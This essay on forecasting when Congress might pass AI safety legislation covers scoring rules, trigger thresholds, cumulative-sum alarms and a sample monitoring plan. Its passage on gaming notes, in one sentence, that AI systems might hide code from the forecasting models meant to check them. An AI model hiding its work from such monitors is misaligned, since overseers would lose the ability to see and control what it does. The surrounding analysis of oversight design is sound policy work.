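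The study's fitted curve suggests, as a rough estimate, that people treat a ratio of 4 as about 3.1 and a ratio of 9 as about 5. A signal with a ratio of 9 should raise a 10% forecast to 50%, but on this curve a typical person would raise it only to about 36%. The curve comes from single signals and even starting odds, so it may not hold for someone who starts at 10%.

These results suggest that during a long quiet period in AI policy, forecasters will raise their estimates too far after each viral resignation or alarming poll, then gradually lower them when nothing follows. The results also suggest that forecasters will raise their estimates too little when conditions really do change, for example because the Speaker schedules a floor vote. Repeated false alarms could plausibly make this second error worse.

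#### How much should a forecast move?

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in betting and financial markets, using a test that doesn't require knowing the true strength of each piece of news, which nobody knows in these markets. The test measures the uncertainty in a forecast of probability f as f(1 − f), which is 0.09 for a 10% forecast. If a forecaster revises correctly, the squared changes in the forecast should add up, on average, to the drop in uncertainty.

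A 10% forecast that doesn't change until the answer arrives illustrates this. One time in ten it jumps to 100%, a squared change of 0.81. The other nine times it drops to 0%, a squared change of 0.01. The average squared change is 0.09, the same as the starting uncertainty.

The market data covered more than 20,000 sporting events and 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500 share index. In both, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and tended to move too little near the end. Option prices swung back and forth for months while traders learned very little, and the pattern reversed about two weeks before expiry. The laboratory result is easier to interpret, because time remaining is only a stand-in for signal strength and option prices also reflect traders' dislike of risk. But the market data show that experienced people with real money at stake make this mistake too, not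 only students in a laboratory.

A forecaster can apply the same test to old forecasts. Moving from 10% to 25%, or back, is a squared change of 0.0225. Four such moves add up to 0.09, the average total over the whole life of a forecast that starts at 10%. A single forecast can exceed the average for good reasons, but if a forecaster's forecasts exceed it when taken together, most of the movement was probably a reaction to noise.

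### Scores while nothing happens

In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme. Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996) that Finley reported success rates above 95% and that critics responded within six months. The full results are in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
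| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, but useless. Finley's warnings caught 55% of the tornadoes and gave a false alarm on 2.6% of the other occasions. That is a likelihood ratio of about 21, far higher than for any of the banking alarms or AI signals discussed earlier. The percentage of correct forecasts hid this skill because occasions without a tornado outnumbered those with one by 54 to one.

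According to NOAA, the American weather agency, General William B. Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed predictions would eventually do more harm than tornadoes.

The Brier score is better than counting correct answers, but it can still mislead during calm periods. Suppose four people forecast whether Congress will pass a certain kind of law each year, making their forecasts at the start of each of ten years. Congress passes one in the tenth year. The table also gives each person's logarithmic score, another measure on which lower is better.

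| Forecaster | Brier score, nine calm years | Brier score, year of the law | Brier score, all ten years | Logarithmic score, all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Infinite |
| Always 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 5% in calm years, 40% in the tenth | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Always 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

Over the whole decade, the third forecaster is clearly the best. But until the tenth year, the person who always gave 0% had a perfect record. An employer choosing among them after nine years would have picked that person, who was certain to miss the law. Even if the true chance of a law is 10% every year, nine calm years in a row happen about 39% of the time.

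In the long run, forecasting 10% every year gets a better Brier score than forecasting 0% if the event happens in more than 5% of years. But it can take centuries for scores to separate a good forecaster from a worse one. Suppose the true chance is 10% a year, and one person always forecasts 10% while another always forecasts 5%. It would take nearly 600 independent years for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. Scoring therefore has to draw on many questions, because a single yearly question about a federal AI statute can't show who understands the subject.

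### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the forecast probability. Like the Brier score, it is proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong.

Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are practically the same, although the first person thought the event 100 times as likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who said 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and their average stays infinitely bad however well they forecast afterwards.

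Tetlock and colleagues argue for the logarithmic score when the aim is to avoid missing a catastrophe. In their study, however, the coarse answer scale pushed many people into saying 0%, so the researchers counted every zero as 1%. That is a sensible repair, but the score depends on the replacement value. The person in the table who always said 0% would score 0.47 if zeros were counted as 1% and 0.69 if they were counted as 0.1%, instead of infinity. It would be better to let people give forecasts as small as they like, and to ask anyone who says 0% whether they would accept an infinitely bad score.

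Neither score can correct for the fact that history runs only once. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% and generalists at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the Brier score. Their reasoning would have been the same either way, and the record can't show whether the true risk was 5%, 13% or something else.

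### Scores after a disaster

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. In the table of four forecasters, the one who always said 90% has by far the best score for the year of the law, at 0.01, but by far the worst over the decade, because that forecast was also 90% in the nine years when nothing happened.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) shows that if people judge forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred, the best strategy is to always predict one. The public mostly pays attention to forecasts on those occasions, so a forecaster has to choose between being honest and looking good.

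Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a yes-or-no event is p and reports f. The expected Brier score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. If reviewers count only the years in which the event happened, the second term disappears and the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. If they count only calm years, the first term disappears and the best report is 0%.

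Reviewers also cause this problem if they count calm years but give them less weight than years with an event. If a year with an event gets w times the weight of a calm year, a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p gets the best expected score by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of ten, someone who believes the chance is 10% does best by reporting 53%, so the weighting rewards exaggeration. This is an example of the general result, which Lerch and colleagues draw on, that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

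*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes scores for forecasts of a quantity, such as centimetres of rain. These scores can put more weight on one part of the range, such as very heavy rain, without rewarding dishonest forecasts. They don't help much with a question about whether Congress will pass a statute, because it has only two possible answers.

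Reviewers can safely sort forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For example, a reviewer could collect every forecast that gave an event a 30% to 50% chance and count how often the event followed. The count includes forecasts where no event followed, so forecasters gain nothing by constantly raising the alarm.

If Congress passes a strong AI law in early 2027, Hashim's post-election forecast will look prescient, and people who gave such a law a 5% chance will look foolish. To judge any of them fairly, we would also need their forecasts for the bills that failed, including forgotten ones.

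## Setting trigger conditions and maintaining the forecast

Relief agencies have much the same problem as people waiting for a window for AI governance. They don't know when the next flood will come, money spent before it may be wasted, and money spent afterwards arrives late. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, pointed out that relief efforts regularly overlooked the time between a warning and a disaster, when evacuation and other quick measures could still reduce harm. Some agencies now agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget, and act as soon as the forecast passes the threshold.

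### Relief money that follows a forecast

The Red Cross federation's (IFRC) emergency fund releases money automatically once a forecast reaches a trigger, according to IFRC's *Disaster Response Emergency Fund annual plan*. The United Nations has a similar scheme for floods in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the scheme's first use, on the Jamuna River in July 2020.

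The scheme had two triggers. The readiness trigger required a forecast, made ten days ahead, that the river had a more than 50% chance of staying above its one-in-five-year flow for three days. The forecast met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began phoning households to check that they could receive money. The activation trigger required a forecast, made five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this condition on 11 July, and the first payments went out three days later. The scheme gave 23,434 households enough money to cover about two weeks of food spending. After the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

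In a later survey, 29% of comparison households recalled going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with about 11% of those who got the cash. Recipients were also more likely to have moved people and animals to safety. The comparison households were on the same lists but lacked a working account with the one mobile-payment company the programme used, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The study also couldn't compare early cash with the same cash paid soon after the flood.

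Two features of the scheme are useful for AI policy. First, the cheap step, making phone calls, had a lower trigger threshold than the expensive one. The Red Cross divides its money in a similar way. *Zimbabwe Drought Early Action Protocol Summary* (2023) reports that a third of the 549,318 Swiss francs for a drought plan was for readiness, while the rest stayed in reserve until the triggers were met. Second, the UN revised the scheme after using it. The scheme paid out again in July 2024, reaching 478,140 people according to Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025), and OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) describes a new version with better forecasting models.

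Triggers are harder to use for AI governance than for floods, though. River forecasts five days ahead are very accurate, and a one-in-five-year flood comes often enough to test a trigger. A false alarm also wastes little of the UN's money, because the money still goes to poor households. People preparing for an AI window should look for work that would still be useful after a false alarm, such as a draft bill that a state could adopt if Congress never does.

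### Signposts for slow change

Planning for sea-level rise is a closer analogy to AI policy, because planners may wait decades for a clear signal. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, decides what to monitor. Planners choose signposts, which are measurements such as sea level or river flow, and watch each for a change that would call for action.

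Flood planners work backwards from when the present defences would no longer be good enough. If a storm barrier would become inadequate in 2060 and a replacement took 25 years, the government would have to decide by 2035, and a useful signal would have to arrive before then. The same subtraction applies to a policy window. If a good draft takes six months to write and the window lasts six weeks, a signal that arrives when the window opens is too late for anyone who hasn't started drafting.

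Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by whether people can measure them, whether they give a signal in time, how often the signal is wrong, whether it convinces decision-makers, and whether it fits the way institutions decide. These aims often conflict. Politicians find flood damage convincing, but severe floods are too rare to reveal a trend quickly. Average summer river flow reveals one sooner but does little to persuade them. The same conflict arises in AI governance, where a growing list of cosponsors can reveal a trend sooner than disasters can, but few people notice it.

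The Delta Programme also matches its response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence can justify research or preparation, but a large, long-lived investment usually needs strong evidence. When early signs of faster sea-level rise appeared, the programme ordered more research and did not change its building schedule.

Few planners set thresholds. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers on adaptive pathways. Of these, 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 set values at which to act.

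### Tripwires for AI

AI rules have the same gap. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examined four prominent frameworks: the American standards agency's voluntary guide to AI risk, China's interim rules on generative AI, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act. Each included a way to update it, but none specified what information would lead to an update. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list.

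Kolt and colleagues don't think an open standard is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some, and an open standard lets regulators respond to those. That is a fair defence of the regulators, but open standards make forecasting harder because no published number shows how close a rule is to changing.

Other proposals would make the trigger explicit, and many tie safeguards to dangerous abilities that a model has already shown. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that waiting for those abilities to appear may be too late and proposes using a forecast instead. A government agency or outside body would run several AI models with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one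 to twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the estimate were high enough, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, given that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model contributed substantially to the deaths. The forecasting models would first have to forecast more frequent events accurately, such as release dates and small security failures.

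The proposal doesn't set a threshold. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but that much smaller risks might too. The proposal also wouldn't help anyone predict the first AI window, because Congress would probably have to pass a law before developers gave outsiders that much access. After such a law, forecasters could track a published number as well as activity in the legislature.

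### How likely is likely enough?

Meteorologists have a simple rule for choosing a threshold. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened, and p the probability of the event. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't act has an expected loss of pL. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L.

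*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the chance of bad weather is above 10%. Simple versions of the rule, such as the one in NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, assume that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, L should include only that half.

Suppose preparation would cost a policy group $50,000, and being ready for a window would be worth $400,000 to it. The group should prepare if the chance of a window is above 12.5%, which is the cost divided by the value. A $200,000 campaign that protected the same $400,000 would need a chance above 50%.

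Suppose the yearly base rate is 10%, and the group has an alarm that sounds before 70% of windows and in 15% of other years. In 1,000 years there would be 100 windows, 70 of them preceded by an alarm, and 135 false alarms in the other 900 years. The chance of a window after an alarm is therefore 70/205, or 34%, which is high enough to justify the preparation but not the campaign. In a year without an alarm, the chance is 30/795, or about 4%.

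The table shows the average yearly cost of three policies, including the losses from windows that catch the group unready.

| Policy | Preparation at $50,000 | Campaign at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Act every year | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Act only after an alarm | $22,250 | $53,000 |

Preparing after each alarm nearly halves losses compared with never preparing, even though two in three alarms are false, but launching the campaign after each alarm is worse than ignoring the alarms.

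L is the least certain number here, because nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of influence over a statute. If L were anywhere between $200,000 and $800,000, the threshold for preparation would be between 6% and 25%, and a 34% chance would still exceed it. The threshold for the campaign would be between 25% and 100%, so the decision whether to campaign depends heavily on a guess about L.

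The probability also has to cover the period in which the action stays useful. At a 10% yearly rate, the chance of a window within two years is 19%, so a draft bill that stays usable that long would be worth writing without waiting for an alarm if it cost an eighth of the loss it would prevent. Media briefings with the same ratio of cost to loss would not be worth preparing that early, because they go stale within months.

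Delay can also lower the probability at which action is justified. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from waiting can multiply while the burden of an early precaution only adds up. Early action that would avoid twice the loss is worth taking at half the probability. The same arithmetic suggests that Abaluck's 10% is far too high to be the lowest trigger for a pause, since a pause would have to be a tenth as bad as human extinction for 10% to be the break-even point.

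### Watch, prepare and commit

A group needs more than one probability threshold because its possible actions differ so much in cost. If it waited for 50% before doing anything, it would have no draft when it needed one, and if it did everything at 12.5%, it would soon run out of money. A workable plan has three tiers: watch, prepare and commit.

Watching for a window means reading bills, recording indicators and keeping up contacts. With $400,000 at stake, this is worth up to about $15,000 a year, even when no trigger condition has been met and the chance of a window opening is 4%.

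Preparing means getting a proposal into usable form. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm suggests having a clear account of the problem and proposals that are short enough to anchor a negotiation and already familiar to the congressional staff who draft laws. For example, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack, a breach of widely used software, became public. But gabsherm also says that trust between advocates and staff takes years to build, so that work can't wait for an alarm and belongs in the watch tier.

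Committing means using up money or goodwill that a group can't recover, for example by dropping other projects or asking allies in Congress for a difficult vote. A second, independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the 34% chance to 51%, just enough to justify the $200,000 campaign.

Public warnings need more caution than private preparation. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models a forecaster whose warnings only some people heed. If that share is fixed, the best threshold for a warning is still C/L. If false alarms make people stop listening, each one reduces the value of later warnings, so the threshold should be higher. A group could reasonably start drafting when the forecast probability reaches 15% but wait until 40% to tell legislators that a window is about to open.

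### Adding up weak signals

Most AI indicators are too weak on their own to move anyone from one tier to another, but three or four weak ones within a few months could still mean that conditions have changed. The cumulative-sum rule, which statisticians developed to detect faults in factory production, is a consistent way to add them up.

Each month, the forecaster adds the natural logarithm of that month's likelihood ratio to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. An alarm is triggered when the total passes a limit chosen in advance.

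Suppose an indicator is positive in 60% of months when a window is approaching and in 20% of other months. A positive month has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it adds the natural log of 3, or 1.10, to the score. A negative month has a ratio of 0.5, so it subtracts 0.69. The limit for the score is 2.

| Month | Reading | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Negative | −0.69 | 0.41 |
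| 3 | Positive | +1.10 | 1.51 |
| 4 | Positive | +1.10 | 2.61, so the alarm sounds |

No single month was enough, and the negative reading delayed the alarm without cancelling it.

Resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero keeps a long calm from delaying detection of a later change. Without the reset, a year of negative months would take the total to −8.3, and passing the limit would then take ten positive months in a row instead of two. The reset is based on the assumption that conditions can change at any time, so earlier quiet months shouldn't offset new evidence.

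The limit determines how often the alarm is wrong. With these numbers, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years on average in a quiet period, and a real change would set off the alarm after four or five months. Raising the limit to 3 would make false alarms rarer, but a run of positive months starting from zero would have to last three months instead of two to set off the alarm.

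Each reading of a real AI indicator should add less to the running total. A rise in the share of people who name AI as a priority, judged earlier to have a ratio of 1.5, adds only 0.41, so it would take five such readings in a row to trigger the alarm. Incident counts, with a judged ratio of 1.1, would take 21. Monthly readings also overlap, because one frightening story can keep a poll high for months. The running total therefore exaggerates the evidence and shouldn't be converted directly into a probability, but is better used as a prompt to redo the forecast.

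### A one-page plan

The plan below is for a small group that wants to influence a federal AI statute. Its probabilities and ratios are illustrative. The plan uses only five indicators because a longer list would be harder to maintain. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* includes completeness and parsimony among its criteria, and the two can conflict. The Delta Programme dealt with this conflict by separating what its planners needed to know from what was nice to know.

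| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | By 3 January 2029, Congress enacts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, in any bill. Export controls or a bare override of state laws don't count. |
| Starting forecast, 5 December 2026 | 15%, made up of 5% for 2027 and 10% for 2028 |
| Tiers, by the chance in the next 12 months | Watch up to 12.5%, prepare above 12.5%, commit above 50% |
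| Indicator 1 | The president says he would sign a named bill with such duties. Multiply the odds by 4. |
| Indicator 2 | Leaders of either chamber schedule a floor vote on such a bill. Multiply by 2. |
| Indicator 3 | At least four Republican senators cosponsor such a bill. Multiply by 2.5. |
| Indicator 4 | At least three of the largest developers endorse the same published bill. Multiply by 2. |
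| Indicator 5 | Add 0.41 for each Navigator poll in which more than 21% put AI in their top five issues, and subtract 0.41 for each other poll, never going below zero. Above 2, hold a full review. |
| Overlap | Use indicators 1 and 2 in full, but only the larger of 3 and 4. |
| Reviews | 1 March, 1 July and 1 November, and within a week of any indicator being met |
| Stepping down | Leave a tier after two scheduled reviews in a row below its threshold. |
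| Expiry | An indicator lapses after 12 months, or sooner if its bill dies. The ratios lapse on 3 January 2028 unless the group renews them. The plan ends on 3 January 2029. |
| Silence | If 2027 ends without a law, set 2028 at 10.5%. If indicators 1 to 4 were also silent all year, set it at 6%. |
| Unlisted events | At each review, the forecaster may double or halve the odds once, with a written reason. After a major shock, make a new forecast within two days. |

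The forecast event is enactment rather than the date the duties take effect, because by that date the group could no longer change the text. The president's position gets the highest ratio because the veto will be the main obstacle. A floor vote gets a ratio of only 2 because it may be symbolic. Four Republican cosponsors would give a Democratic bill the 60 votes it needs in the Senate.

If the president offered in early 2027 to sign a bill, the chance of a law within 12 months would rise from 5% to 17%, and the group would start preparing. Four Republican cosponsors alone would raise it to 12%, just short of the level at which the group would start preparing. If both happened and leaders also scheduled a vote, the odds would rise twentyfold, from 1:19 to about even (a 51% chance), and the group would commit.

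The entry on silence accounts for both the absence of a law in 2027 and the silence of the indicators. If 2027 passes without a law, 5 of every 100 possible histories are ruled out. Of the remaining 95, 10 have a law in 2028, so the forecast for 2028 becomes 10.5%. Now suppose at least one of the first four indicators would have been met during 2027 in 60% of the histories that lead to a law in 2028, and in 30% of the others. Meeting none of them then has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, or 0.57, which lowers the forecast to about 6%. The group should make this reduction once, at the end of the year. If it also lowered the forecast after each quiet month, it would count the same silence twice.

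Expiry dates matter most in quiet periods, when nobody has another reason to review the plan. The Red Cross approves funding for its plans for up to five years, according to IFRC's *Anticipatory Pillar of the DREF*. That would be too long for AI policy, because one election can change which party controls the House or Senate. A plan that lasts for a single Congress is easier to defend.

### Gaming, drift and surprises

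People who know about a trigger can try to manipulate it. Under Abaluck's scheme, developers would have a strong reason to hide research that might raise the forecast. Abaluck proposes audits of what the forecasting models see, large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. AI systems might also hide code from the models that check them, and Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent this.

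Outsiders are less likely to manipulate a private plan's indicators, because few of them know its thresholds or would gain by crossing them. The indicators can still mislead, so the sample plan requires companies to endorse a published bill and does not count general praise for regulation. The group's own staff may be a bigger problem, because someone who wants money for a campaign will be tempted to count a partial endorsement as the last of the four required. The group can reduce this risk by having a person with no stake in the spending decide whether a threshold has been met.

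Politics can also weaken a plan over time. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues found that few adaptive plans had been fully carried out. They blame inflexible planning rules, developers seeking quick profits, short political cycles and officials' reluctance to create uncertainty. AI policy moves faster than coastal planning. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone cites the change of emphasis between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and advises expecting such swings and having blueprints ready for the next rise in interest.

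A group under that kind of pressure may quietly move its thresholds, perhaps lowering them after an exciting month and raising them when money is short. It should be able to change them, since fixed thresholds would soon be out of date, but a change should apply only from the next review. The group should also keep the old version so it can later check whether the revision helped.

No list of indicators will cover everything. A plan written in spring 2026 might well have included a serious break-in by AI agents, but probably not the researcher's resignation that reportedly prompted the Senate talks. Haasnoot and colleagues compare broad monitoring to scanning the whole horizon with radar and focused monitoring to studying one object through binoculars, and think planners need to do both. In the sample plan, the indicators provide focused monitoring, and the entry for unlisted events provides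 a crude form of broad monitoring. The plan limits routine adjustments to a factor of two because people tend to overreact to weak news.

That limit would be a mistake after a shock on the scale of September 11, when the old odds may no longer be informative, so the plan calls for making a new forecast within two days instead of multiplying the old odds again. The 2022 gun law took only a month, so a group that waited for its next scheduled review could have missed the whole window.
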